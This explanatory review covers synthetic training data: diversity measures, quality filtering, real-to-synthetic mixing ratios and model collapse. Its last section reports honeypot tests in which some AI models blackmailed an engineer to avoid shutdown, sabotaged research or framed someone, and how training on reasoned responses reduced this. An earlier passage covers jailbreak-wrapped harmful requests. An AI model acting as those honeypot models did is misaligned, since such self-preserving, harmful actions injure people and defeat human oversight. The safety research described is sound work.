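The number of clusters also depends on the minimum cluster size. When a cluster needed at least five members, Lingo and Chhajer's method for reducing repetition produced 17.7 clusters and plain prompting produced 11.0. When the minimum was three, their method produced 19.7 and plain prompting produced 32.7. A team comparing two generators should therefore use more than one measure and read some of the examples for which the measures give conflicting results.

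### Rough drafts from a base model

Base models write more varied examples, but they follow instructions poorly and make more mistakes. *BARE*, short for Base-Refine, uses a base model to draft each example and an instruction-tuned model to improve it. In one case, the base model wrote a maths problem and answered it incorrectly, and the second model clarified the question and corrected the reasoning. The second model revises one draft at a time and is instructed to keep the draft's idea, so the average similarity between examples hardly changes.

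Zhu and colleagues used each method to generate 1,000 problems in the style of GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems. They then trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on each generated set and tested it on 500 real GSM8K problems.

| Who wrote the draft | Who refined it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 21.8% |
| Instruction-tuned Llama | Nobody | 17.8% |
| Base Llama | Nobody | 22.4% |
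| Instruction-tuned Llama | Instruction-tuned Llama | 25.4% |
| Base Llama | Instruction-tuned Llama | 29.8% |
| Instruction-tuned Llama | GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Base Llama | GPT-4o | 35.8% |

Problems from the instruction-tuned model alone made the small model worse. Having the same model refine them added 7.6 points, and replacing its drafts with the base model's added another 4.4. Refinement therefore accounts for more of the gain than the base model does. The base model's advantage was similar with GPT-4o as the refiner, at 5.0 points, which makes it less likely to be chance. (The paper also gives 32.8% for the all-Llama version of *BARE*, without explaining the difference.)

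*BARE* did not always improve the data. With the 70B Llama models, its data for HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, was no better than data from the instruction-tuned model alone. The tests also came from the same benchmarks that the generated data imitated, so the gains in other tests show better performance on familiar tasks, not robustness.

### What a quality score leaves out

Zhu and colleagues measured the quality of individual examples by mixing each synthetic example with three real ones and asking GPT-4o to pick the one with the lowest quality. For some datasets, GPT-4o missed the synthetic example more than 75% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the synthetic examples were so typical that GPT-4o picked unusual real ones instead.

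A filter built on such a judge may favour typical examples, but a team can protect unusual ones by scoring the selected set as a whole. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, describe a method from Bukharin and Zhao that selects the set S with the highest value of

αq(S) + (1 − α)d(S)

Here q is the average quality of the selected examples, and α is the weight given to quality. The diversity term d measures how similar each example in the original pool is to its nearest selected example, averaged here over the pool.

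Suppose the pool has three nearly identical polite refund requests, each with a quality of 0.9, and one messy forwarded email chain with a quality of 0.5. The chain's similarity to each polite request is 0.2, and the team can keep two tickets. Two polite requests have an average quality of 0.9 and a diversity of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2)/4 = 0.8. One polite request and the chain have an average quality of 0.7 and a diversity of 1. The totals are equal at α = 0.5, so the team keeps the chain only if it gives more weight to diversity than to quality.

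When Bukharin and Zhao trained models on data selected in this way, favouring quality gave better results overall, while favouring diversity gave better results on the hardest instructions. Havrilla and colleagues also cite a study of image classifiers trained on generated pictures, in which Fan and colleagues found that datasets with more recognisable pictures tended to be less varied. Classifiers trained on those datasets did well on familiar test images but worse on images from a different collection. This fits the poor results that the newer image generators gave on real photographs, since their pictures were clear but very similar.

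From studies like these, Havrilla and colleagues conclude that quality mainly improves in-distribution performance and diversity mainly improves out-of-distribution performance. They also list exceptions, including studies in which more diverse data was associated with worse performance, and say that different studies need different measures of diversity. These differing measures make results hard to compare between studies, so an experiment that filters one pool of examples in several ways is more informative.

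### Filtering one pool for quality, diversity or both

Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with maths problems in *SPARQ*. Havrilla also led the 2024 survey, so the experiment is not an independent test of the survey's conclusion.

They started with the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition-style questions, and had Gemma-2-27B write new problems based on them. A smaller student model, Gemma-2-9B, attempted each new problem 16 times. The solve rate is the fraction of attempts that reached the answer the generator intended, and quality is defined as

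quality = 1 − solve rate, if the solve rate is between 0.1 and 0.9

and 0 otherwise. "Quality" here therefore means difficulty for this student, with trivial and apparently impossible problems excluded.

The diversity measure used a model to label each problem with up to three skills, such as algebra or factoring, from a list of 100. A set of problems is more diverse if it covers more skills and more combinations of skills.

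About 150,000 of 300,000 generated problems had a quality above zero. Havrilla and colleagues paired each with one of the student's successful solutions, then chose between 4,096 and 32,768 problems in different ways:

- at random
- for quality, with an average of about 0.8
- for diversity, by covering as many skills as possible
- for both, by choosing a diverse set of skill combinations and then hard problems within each.

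They trained the student on each selection and tested it on new MATH problems and on AIME, a harder competition. Since the seeds came from MATH, AIME is the out-of-distribution test.

Filtering for both quality and diversity did best or nearly best on both tests at almost every dataset size. A model trained on 32,768 examples chosen this way scored 45.5% on MATH, within 1.5 points of the best model in the study, which had trained on about 500,000 examples. Filtering for both beat random selection by up to 3 points. Filtering for quality alone did better on MATH than filtering for diversity alone. In a separate comparison, raising the average quality from 0.2 to 0.8 added more than 2.5 points.

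On AIME, diversity mattered more. The student trained on diverse data solved 25% of problems at least once in 96 attempts, compared with 19% for the student trained on randomly chosen data. Selecting for quality as well made little further difference.

This is real evidence that diversity helps under distribution shift, but the advantage became clear only at 16 or more attempts, and a score that counts any success in 96 attempts favours a model whose attempts vary. Suppose one model always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 5% chance of solving each problem on every attempt. Both average 5% on a single attempt. Over 96 independent attempts, the first still solves 5%, while the second solves 1 − 0.95<sup>96</sup>, or about 99%. The gain on AIME is therefore most useful where something can check many attempts and pick the right one, and less useful for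 a ticket classifier, which gets one attempt.

AIME exams are also short, with 15 questions each, so a gap of six percentage points may represent only a few problems. But the gap persisted across different amounts of training data, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The "diversity" selection drew only on problems that had already passed the difficulty limits and had a solution that agreed with the intended answer. The result supports choosing varied examples from a checked pool, but does not show what would happen without the checks.

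### Why generating for diversity did worse

An earlier experiment in the same paper seems to contradict this result. Havrilla and colleagues compared methods of generating problems, allowing each method about 320,000 problems. The simplest method always drew its seed problems at random from the original MATH problems. The most elaborate method kept adding its hardest new problems to the seeds and drew evenly from combinations of skills.

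The elaborate method produced more diverse training data than the simple method, with about 3,000 skill combinations compared with 2,000, but the model trained on it did worse. That model scored 44% on MATH, while the one trained on the simple method's data scored 47%. The student had scored 38% before training on synthetic problems. The simple method also led to better results on AIME.

Havrilla and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is that the simple method produced more usable training data from the same number of problems, because more of its problems were ones the student could sometimes solve. The filtering experiment removed this difference by using the same number of training examples each time.

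The quality score can also be high for a problem whose intended answer is wrong. Suppose the student makes the same mistake as the intended answer in 2 of its 16 attempts. The problem's solve rate is 0.125, so its quality is 0.875. A sound problem that the student solves in 12 of 16 attempts has a quality of only 0.25. The elaborate method would choose the flawed problem as a seed and probably generate more flawed problems from it. When Havrilla and colleagues checked the answers with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found that problems with low solve rates were more likely to be invalid.

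Harder problems still helped when used only for training, despite the extra errors. So a flawed quality score seems to do more damage when used to choose the seeds for the next round than when used to filter a finished pool. A team that doesn't fully trust its score is safer generating widely from sound seeds and selecting for diversity and quality afterwards.

### Studies that report benchmark averages

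Chen and colleagues ran the largest experiments on diversity in pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns from a large body of general text. They trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 34 billion tokens of real text plus various synthetic sets. Average accuracy on eight question-answering and common-sense benchmarks rose with scores on their clustering measure of diversity. The larger model gained more from diversity, and the benefit was greater after fine-tuning than before.

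More topics generally improved both diversity and accuracy. More passages per topic tended to help at first, but the benefit levelled off or reversed at 30, the highest number tested. However, Chen and colleagues repeated the smaller datasets, the smallest almost eight times, to equalise the amount of synthetic text at 4.5 billion tokens. Some of the harm attributed to low diversity may have come from this repetition.

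Of the prompts compared, the one asking GPT-4o to write in several styles and for different personas produced the most diverse text and the best models. Personas may have helped more here than in the maths problems because a textbook passage for a nurse can explain different things from one for an engineer, while changing the person in a maths problem doesn't change the calculation.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect in text classification. Without examples in the prompt, raising the generator's temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 increased DCScore, a measure of diversity, from 482 to 2,082 and classifier accuracy from 89.1% to 90.4%. With examples, the same change increased DCScore from 1,376 to 2,048 and accuracy from 70.1% to 73.4%. At the two lower temperatures, the datasets generated with examples were at least as diverse as those generated without them, but classifiers trained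 on them were much less accurate, so DCScore is a poor guide for choosing between ways of prompting.

Neither study changed the kind of input to see whether the more diverse data made the model more robust.

### Varied, but unlike the real data

These diversity measures compare synthetic examples only with one another, so they don't show whether the examples vary in the same ways as real data. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) show how much this limitation can matter in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*. They generated datasets at seven levels of diversity for two tasks, answering questions about long documents and completing short stories. They controlled the diversity of the stories by changing the number of seed topics, and that of the questions by replacing some with paraphrases of others. They then fine-tuned three models, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, and measured their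 loss on real test data.

In the main experiment, greater diversity lowered the loss on both tasks, but even the most diverse synthetic data was worse than real data. For the questions, this may be partly because the synthetic set was less diverse than the real one. Lower diversity can't explain the result for the stories, because the synthetic stories had more distinct five-word sequences than the real ones and covered a wider region of embedding space, including most of the region covered by real stories.

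Zhu, Lin and colleagues blame distribution shift. The synthetic story completions differed in length from real ones, and a statistical measure of the distance between the two distributions was 2.5 to 3.0, compared with about 0.01 for the questions. This may explain why real data did better, but not how the synthetic sets ranked. More diverse story data was generally further from real data, yet it led to lower loss.

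The benefit of diversity also depended on the model. In a follow-up that varied the amount of question-answering data, the smallest model got worse as the data became more diverse, while the 1-billion-parameter model improved and then declined. Both tasks used real test examples from the same collections as the seeds, so the results show how well models trained on synthetic data handle real examples, but not how well they handle a new domain.

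### One generator or several

Using several generators is an easy way to add variety, since each tends to produce different patterns of text. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) started with about 15,000 human-written answers to a wide range of questions and had language models write new answers to the same questions. One synthetic dataset came from a single Llama model, and another came from four models, including Llama. They used these answers and the human ones to fine-tune Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

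They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model can predict a text more easily. On held-out human answers, models trained on data from several sources had lower perplexity than those trained on data from one. The multi-source models' output was also more varied. The original 8B model's perplexity on the responses of its fine-tuned versions averaged 1.26 after single-source training, 1.38 after multi-source training and 2.68 after training on human answers. Using four generators therefore recovered only a small part of the variety in human answers.

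The single source and the model being trained were always Llama models, so the advantage of using several sources may come partly from learning from a non-Llama model. Schaffelder and Gatt also note that mixing generators changes style and safety behaviour as well as diversity.

They tested a harder shift with harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's refusals. For the 70B model, the effect of using several sources depended on the size of those sources. Single-source data from a small model led to the most responses that were both harmful and well written. With several sources, such responses became more common as the source models got larger, perhaps because large models refuse in conflicting ways. Another Llama model graded the responses, and people did not check its grades. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that data that broadens a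 model's writing also makes its refusals more robust.

### When a diversity filter leaves too little

Lingo and Chhajer tried to prevent repetition with three techniques. The generator estimates the probability that another model would produce the same idea, and their software discards ideas with estimates above 10%. The software also rejects any idea whose embedding similarity to an earlier one exceeds 0.85. Before each batch, it rewrites the prompt to list recent ideas and point to neglected categories. Together, these techniques eliminated near-duplicates between early and late batches, at a cost of about 50 cents per 1,000 ideas.

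With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the generator, rewriting the prompts reduced the share of ideas that the similarity filter rejected from 30.1% to 11.0%.

Discarding obvious ideas suits brainstorming better than training data. In a set of 1,000 packaging ideas from plain prompting, the obviousness rule would have rejected 852, of which 826 were not near-duplicates of earlier ideas. Such a rule applied to support tickets could throw out the ordinary refund requests that make up much of the inbox.

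Lingo and Chhajer tested whether the filtered data was useful by training a classifier to sort the generated items into categories the generator had named. For the exam questions, the classifier's F1 score rose as the filtering got weaker.

| Exam questions | Training examples | Test examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three techniques, similarity limit 0.85 | 54 | 14 | 12.7% |
| All three techniques, similarity limit 0.90 | 164 | 41 | 44.9% |
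| Plain prompting, no filter | 355 | 89 | 83.8% |

Lingo and Chhajer conclude that the strict version left too few examples to learn from, but the filter had kept 919 of 1,000 questions. Most of the shortage arose because the questions were spread over so many categories that few categories had enough examples to use. Diversity can therefore leave too few usable examples even when a filter rejects very little.

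The 83.8% does not show that repetitive data is better, because each classifier was tested on questions from its own dataset. The unfiltered questions included many near-duplicates, so some test questions probably had close copies in the training data. At the other extreme, 14 test questions are too few for a reliable score. A fair comparison would test all three classifiers on the same set of real exam questions.

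The best setting also varied by subject. For packaging ideas, relaxing the limit to 0.90 lowered F1 from 30.5% to 14.2%, but the classifier then had to choose among 22 categories instead of 9. Before training, a team that filters for diversity should count the remaining examples of each kind and generate more where there are too few.

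## How much synthetic data to mix with real data

Real examples can fill gaps that a generator leaves even when its output is varied. For instance, adding real recordings to synthetic children's speech cut the error on real children's speech by more than 40%. But teams that use synthetic data usually have few real examples, so they have to decide how large the synthetic share should be.

### The best weight for a simple average

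Suppose the team only wants to estimate the average of one measurement over all real tickets. The average of its real sample is unbiased, but the sample is small, so this estimate has variance A. The generator can produce as many tickets as the team likes, so their average has almost no sampling noise, but it differs from the true value by a fixed bias b. The team combines the two averages, giving weight α to the synthetic one and 1 − α to the real one.

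The combined estimate has variance (1 − α)²A and bias αb. If B stands for b², the expected squared error is

error = (1 − α)²A + α²B

Setting the derivative, −2(1 − α)A + 2αB, to zero gives the best weight:

α = A / (A + B)

If A is 0.01 and the bias is 0.1, B is also 0.01. The best weight is then 0.5, and the error is 0.005, half the error from the real data alone.

Now suppose the team moves to a new domain, where its real data is still unbiased but the synthetic bias is 0.3.

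| Weight on synthetic data | Error with a bias of 0.1 | Error with a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1 | 0.0082 | 0.0090 |
| 0.2 | 0.0068 | 0.0100 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |

The old weight of 0.5 now gives an error of 0.025, two and a half times the error from real data alone. The best weight has dropped to 0.1, and any weight above 0.2 is worse than using no synthetic data. Tests in the old domain would still show 0.5 as the best weight.

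The best weight also falls as real data accumulates. With ten times as many real tickets, A drops to 0.001 and the best weight at a bias of 0.1 drops from 0.5 to about 0.09. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves the related result that the error caused by the mismatch between real and synthetic data does not vanish if the synthetic share stays fixed while the total amount of data grows. In the example, keeping α at 0.5 leaves an error of at least 0.0025 no matter how many real tickets the team collects.

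At the best weight, the error is AB/(A + B), which is always below A, so a little synthetic data helps however biased it is. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (2024) describes this as a form of Stein's paradox, the finding that pulling an average towards an arbitrary point can make it more accurate. But the gain may be tiny. With a bias of 3, the best weight is about 0.001 and the error falls by about 0.1%. The gain also depends on choosing a good weight, which is hard without real data from the domain where the team will use the model.

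### The same trade-off in trained models

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, extended this reasoning to trained models. In their theory, a model minimises a loss that gives weight λ to synthetic data and 1 − λ to real data. Leaving out constant factors, its expected error on new real inputs is at most

R + λξW + (1 − λ)G

Here R is the lowest error that any permitted model could achieve. W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the synthetic examples would have to move to match the real distribution, and ξ is a scaling factor. G reflects how much the model depends on the particular real examples in its training set. More synthetic data makes the W term larger and the G term smaller, so the bound is U-shaped, like the columns of the table. If W is zero, the best λ is 1.

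Shidani and colleagues tested the theory by training a model to outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. They started with 100 real scans and added between 0.25 and 8 synthetic images for each real one. The loss on 20 other real scans fell at first, was lowest at about two synthetic images per real one, and then rose. When they added real scans instead, the loss kept falling. When they made the synthetic images noisier, and so less like real ones, the U-shaped loss curve became sharper.

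The generator learned from the rest of the same scan collection, which was far larger than the 100 scans used to train the lesion model. The synthetic images could therefore pass on information from many other real patients, an advantage few teams could give their own generators.

In a second experiment, the real training scans came from one research company and the test scans from another. The generator had learned from the second company's scans, so the synthetic data was closer to the test data than the real training data was. This reverses the earlier example. If the real data has a bias c of its own, the formula becomes

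error = (1 − α)²A + ((1 − α)c + αb)²

With A at 0.01, c at 0.3 and b at 0.1, the error is 0.1 for real data alone, 0.0425 for an even mixture and 0.01 for synthetic data alone. In the experiment, good synthetic images improved results significantly, but when the synthetic images were noisy, adding more real scans from the wrong company could work better. Under domain shift, the best synthetic share can therefore be larger or smaller, depending on which data is closer to the inputs the model receives in use.

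Shidani and colleagues suggest one or two synthetic examples per real one as a rule of thumb. Their theory can't yet replace trial and error, because its predictions can depend on how the data is scaled. For the brain scans, it predicted a best ratio of 1.958 with the pixel values on their original scale, very close to the observed 2. After they rescaled the values to unit variance, a routine step that doesn't change the images' content, it predicted 0.12.

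### Shares chosen by validation loss

The largest set of experiments on how much synthetic data to mix with real data concerns language-model pre-training. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed unfiltered web text with three kinds of synthetic text, all generated by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

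| Synthetic text | Best share found |
|---|---|
| Web pages rephrased in the style of Wikipedia | About 30% |
| Web pages rewritten as questions and answers | About 50% in small runs, falling towards 30% in larger ones |
| Textbook chapters written from an outline | Often under 5% in small runs, rising in larger ones |

These percentages are approximate because the search for the best shares lists no settings between 20% and 50%, although the main experiments also tested 33%. The exact share mattered little for rephrased text, where 33% and 67% gave similar results as the amount of data grew. It mattered more for synthetic textbooks. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 33% textbooks overtook one trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, while a model trained on 67% textbooks stayed behind.

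"Best" here means the lowest validation loss, which measures how well a model predicts held-out text. Kang and colleagues did not test robustness, which they list as further work along with standard language benchmarks. A different measure might well have favoured different shares. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), perplexity, which is calculated from validation loss, kept improving as the amount of synthetic text increased, but scores on most question-answering benchmarks peaked and then fell. A team that chose the amount by perplexity would have used too much synthetic text to get the best scores on those benchmarks.

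The gain from rephrased text also can't come from the trade-off described above. In that example, synthetic data is extra. Kang and colleagues fixed the total number of tokens, so every synthetic token replaced a real one. If n examples are all equally noisy, with variance σ², and a share s of them has squared bias B, their plain average has the error

error = σ²/n + s²B

This is lowest when s is zero. Yet at larger data budgets, a mixture with one-third rephrased text reached the same loss as web text five to ten times faster. Rephrased pages must therefore offer something that unfiltered web pages do not, perhaps clearer writing and less junk. Similarity to the test data doesn't explain the speedup. When Kang and colleagues compared word frequencies, the web text was closest to the test sets, but it did not train the best models.

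Studies also disagree about how model size affects the best share of synthetic data. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated a high synthetic share slightly less well. In *Continually self-improving AI*, the best share rose from about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model to about 25% for a 6-billion-parameter model, and 25% was the highest share tested at that size. The results may differ because the second study had a limited supply of real text, so synthetic text partly replaced repeated pages.

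A high share of synthetic data isn't always harmful. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested synthetic shares from 10% to 90% in 10-point steps, with the total fixed at 21 billion tokens, and all nine mixtures beat a web-text baseline on downstream tasks. However, the baseline and the mixtures used web text from different collections, so the synthetic text may not account for all of the improvement.

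Small training runs may at least help a team predict the best share of synthetic data for a large one. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) fits a formula to small runs to predict the best fraction of rewritten text, after subtracting the compute needed to write it. The predictions were accurate at larger budgets, but they too were predictions of loss.

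### Crop images and medical records

Much higher shares of synthetic data can work when real data is scarce and the simulator is good. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (Darvishpour, Cieslak and Runions, 2026) trained a model to count the branches on canola plants, using the same 400 real images each time and adding up to 29 simulated images per real one. The model did best with seven simulated images per real one, a synthetic share of 87.5%. Ratios from 5 to 22 helped, but higher ratios made the model worse than training on real images alone.

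They then tried much larger synthetic sets and varied how often each branch count appeared.

| Simulated images added | Mix of branch counts | Average counting error |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.069 |
| 2,800 | The simulator's own | 0.988 |
| 18,000 | Every count equally common | 1.700 |
| 18,000 | Same as in the real images | 0.942 |
| 18,000 | Real mix, smoothed across neighbouring counts | 0.912 |
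| 36,000 | 90% of the way from equal to real | 1.211 |

The 18,000 images work out to 45 per real image, twice the supposed limit of 22. With a realistic mix of counts, they still gave better results than any ratio in the first experiment. In terms of the formula, correcting the mix reduced the bias, which raised the best weight. Some bias must have remained, because 36,000 images were too many even with a good mix.

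Smoothing probably helped because it added some plants with rare branch counts. Requiring at least 10 images for every count also helped slightly (0.993), but requiring 100 hurt (1.109), perhaps because it made rare plants too common. The smallest differences may be noise, since two tests of the real mix gave 0.942 and 0.955. Darvishpour and colleagues calculated the real mix from all 788 real images, including the test images, which may have made the results look slightly better than they are.

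The limit was much lower for medical records. In *Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples*, Donato de Souza and Zanchettin (2025) ran about 18,000 experiments with six medical datasets, seven generators and twelve kinds of prediction model. Adding 22.7% synthetic data changed accuracy little, and 45.4% was often safe too. Many models began to drift from the real-data baseline at 68.2%, and performance typically fell significantly at 90.9%. That last figure means ten synthetic records per real one if it is a share of the mixture, or slightly less than one if it is relative to the amount of real data. On either reading, the limit is lower than for the canola model, which was still benefiting at ten to one.

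The medical results also varied by dataset and generator. Removing the synthetic records that were hardest to learn made the results more consistent, but the tests used records from the same datasets, so they can't show whether removing those records reduced robustness.

### Why no single ratio carries over

| Study | Task | Best synthetic share | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shidani and colleagues | Outlining brain lesions | About 67% | Amount of real data |
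| Darvishpour and colleagues | Counting canola branches | 87.5% | Amount of real data |
| Kang and colleagues | Pre-training on rephrased text | About 30% | Total amount of data |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | Pre-training a 6-billion-parameter model | About 25% | Total amount of data |

The best shares differ partly because of what each study held fixed, shown in the last column. Raising the synthetic share adds data when the amount of real data is fixed but replaces real data when the total is fixed, so a lower best share is unsurprising in the second case. A team with 400 real tickets and no way to get more has a fixed amount of real data, so it shouldn't take its ratio from a study that fixed the total.

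The quality of the generator matters too. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) trained detectors to find objects in unfamiliar camouflage. Detectors generally got worse when synthetic images made up more than 25–50% of the training data, and one way of altering the images gave its best result at 50%. How much worse they got depended on the image generator. With synthetic images alone, detectors scored 54.9 on a standard accuracy measure when the images came from Qwen and about 30 when they came from Flux.2 Dev.

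The best mixture can also depend on the model being trained. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) selected 100,000 synthetic driving examples for each of two models from the same pool. The two selections shared only about 57,000 examples, and each model did worse when trained on the other's selection than on its own.

The effect of training time can be mistaken for an effect of the mixing ratio. In *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (2026), an air-traffic speech recogniser made fewer errors with 30% synthetic data than with 50% or 70%. But the checkpoint chosen for the 30% model had trained for 350 steps, while the one for the real-only model had trained for 100. Models with a higher share of synthetic data had also seen fewer real examples at any given step. The paper warns against treating 30% as a general optimum.

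A team therefore has to try several shares of synthetic data and score the model trained on each with real examples. If it expects the inputs to change, some of those examples should come from the new domain, since the best share for the old domain can be far too high for the new one. In the averaging example, the best weight for the old domain was five times the best weight for the new one.

### Mixing unrelated text into a narrow dataset

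The added data doesn't have to relate to the task. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow datasets, such as synthetic documents asserting false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model on the first few words of unrelated web pages, before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in its internal activations. When they added this average change to the activations while the fine-tuned model answered ordinary questions, it started writing text like its fine-tuning data. For example, a model asked for a joke about a barista could respond with cake recipes.

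An investigating agent with access to these traces identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models did so in 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cake-related text whatever the input. To check, they removed the average change that fine-tuning had made in three models. All three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text.

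They then mixed 40,000 of the synthetic documents with web text. Adding just 4,000 web samples weakened the traces substantially. With 40,000, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general topic. With 80,000, the models' altered answers were about as similar to the fine-tuning data as ordinary answers were.

Mixing in web samples made the models learn the intended facts less well. This was worst for Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces had disappeared with only 4,000 web samples. Martin and Roger found a similar drawback when they shuffled instruction-following data together with their classification data. Minder and colleagues did not test performance on new kinds of task, so fewer traces may not mean a more robust model.

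### Retraining on mixtures again and again

A mixture that works once may not work if each new model generates some of the next one's training data. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) proved that, for a family of simple statistical models, even a very small amount of real data can prevent model collapse in this situation. A version of the paper appeared in Physical Review Letters in May 2026, and Tom's Guide presented the result as a simple fix in *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'*.

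For example, a model could estimate a coin's chance of heads from some flips, generate new flips with that chance, and estimate again from those. On average the estimate doesn't change, but each sample moves it a little at random. Eventually a sample comes out all heads or all tails, and after that the model can only produce that side. If the first estimate was 60% heads, the chance of ending with only heads is 60%. Adding one real flip to each round lets the model produce both sides again, because the missing side will eventually turn up.

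Escaping collapse is much easier than being accurate. For a fair coin with m real flips in each round, the theory implies that the long-run estimate has a standard deviation of

1 / (2√(2m + 1))

provided the model generates many more flips than that itself. With one real flip per round, the estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. The standard deviation is about 11 percentage points with 10 real flips and 3.5 with 100. Generating more synthetic flips does not reduce it. Jangjoo and colleagues also caution that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from their models.

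*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a learner that keeps the data from every round but can't tell which examples are synthetic. When the learner estimates an average by weighting all examples equally, the variance after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/t as long as the synthetic share s is at most half. Above half, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t<sup>2(1−s)</sup>. Halving the variance therefore takes four times as many rounds at a share of 75%, compared with twice as many at a share of half or less.

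Synthetic data can make a classification error permanent. Amin and colleagues consider a kind of input that makes up one in n cases, where n is the number of examples in each round. The first round has about a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the first model has to guess the label. If it guesses wrong, it adds more wrong labels in later rounds, and standard training teaches the model whichever label is more common. When the synthetic share, s, is above half, the wrong labels may stay more common forever. The chance of this is 2s − 1, or 50% when s is 75%.

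The problem would hardly show in overall accuracy. With 1,000 examples per round, the model would get every case of that kind wrong, but its accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

Other training methods avoid this problem at any synthetic share, as long as some real data keeps arriving. In one of them, synthetic labels come from the previous model and always agree with it. Any label that contradicts that model must therefore be real, and the learner can use those labels to find where the model was wrong. Amin and colleagues proved that the error then shrinks towards zero, although the method requires knowing the synthetic share. A team that generates its own data can more simply record the source of every example and give real labels more weight. Text collected from the web usually has no such record.

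## Synthetic data in safety training and safety classifiers

Rare cases matter most in safety training. A developer that never wants its model to blackmail anyone has almost no real examples of a model with the chance to do so, so it has to generate them. Its tests are usually synthetic too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's experience with this approach on its Claude models.

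In 2025, Anthropic tested its own and other companies' models in fictional scenarios that offered an unethical way to reach a goal, and some models took it. In one scenario, a model that was about to be shut down could blackmail an engineer over an affair. Kutasov and colleagues call such scenarios honeypots, and they attribute Claude 4's failures mainly to a gap in what its safety training covered. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the honeypots the model worked on its own with software tools.

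### Good behaviour without good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, along with responses. A judging model kept the transcripts in which the assistant did nothing unethical, and they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of them. Its average rate of misbehavior across three honeypot tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the transcripts with Anthropic's usual reward model worked even less well.

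Distribution shift can't explain this, because the training scenarios closely resembled the test. The judge had also approved every example.

Next they changed the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt during generation, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model trained on the responses without them. The same kind of filter then removed any unethical behaviour. Training on this data cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and increasing the data from about 29 million tokens to 85 million cut misbehaviour to about 1%.

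The judge's check did not distinguish the two kinds of data because it covered only the assistant's actions. In one original transcript, an assistant that assesses damaged ship propellers spends most of its response explaining why a rival system is dangerous, then declines to sabotage it. In a transcript generated with the extra instructions, an assistant facing a similar temptation explains why altering performance data would be falsification and looks for legitimate ways to object. Both transcripts pass the check, but only the second gives reasons that would apply to a different temptation.

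Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The extra instructions also told the assistant to voice disagreement openly and leave final decisions to people, so better reasoning may not be the only cause. Cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of examples isn't the explanation.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Training on copies of a test may also stop the test from working as a warning. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset of conversations quite different from the test, in which the user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences do more without human approval. Claude explains the trade-offs and says that the people responsible for the grid should set the limit.

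Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot scenarios.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the honeypot tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Honeypot scenarios, responses approved by a judge | 15% |
| Honeypot scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
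| Advice, without the step that rewrote the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrote the responses | 19% |

The last row shows that careful curation helped rather than hurt. In the final step of the pipeline, Claude compared each response with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without that step, training on the advice conversations was barely better than no extra training. Both kinds of data needed good responses, so the advice conversations' difference from the test can't fully explain why they worked.

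Claude had also rewritten the prompts, partly to make them less tidy, but this mattered less. The problems listed in its guidance included system prompts that kept starting with "You are", and users who introduced themselves by name and wrote long, well-organised messages. Skipping the rewrite raised misbehaviour only to 2%, which was within the margin of error. But the honeypots are also constructed scenarios, so they are a poor test of whether tidy prompts leave a model unprepared for untidy users.

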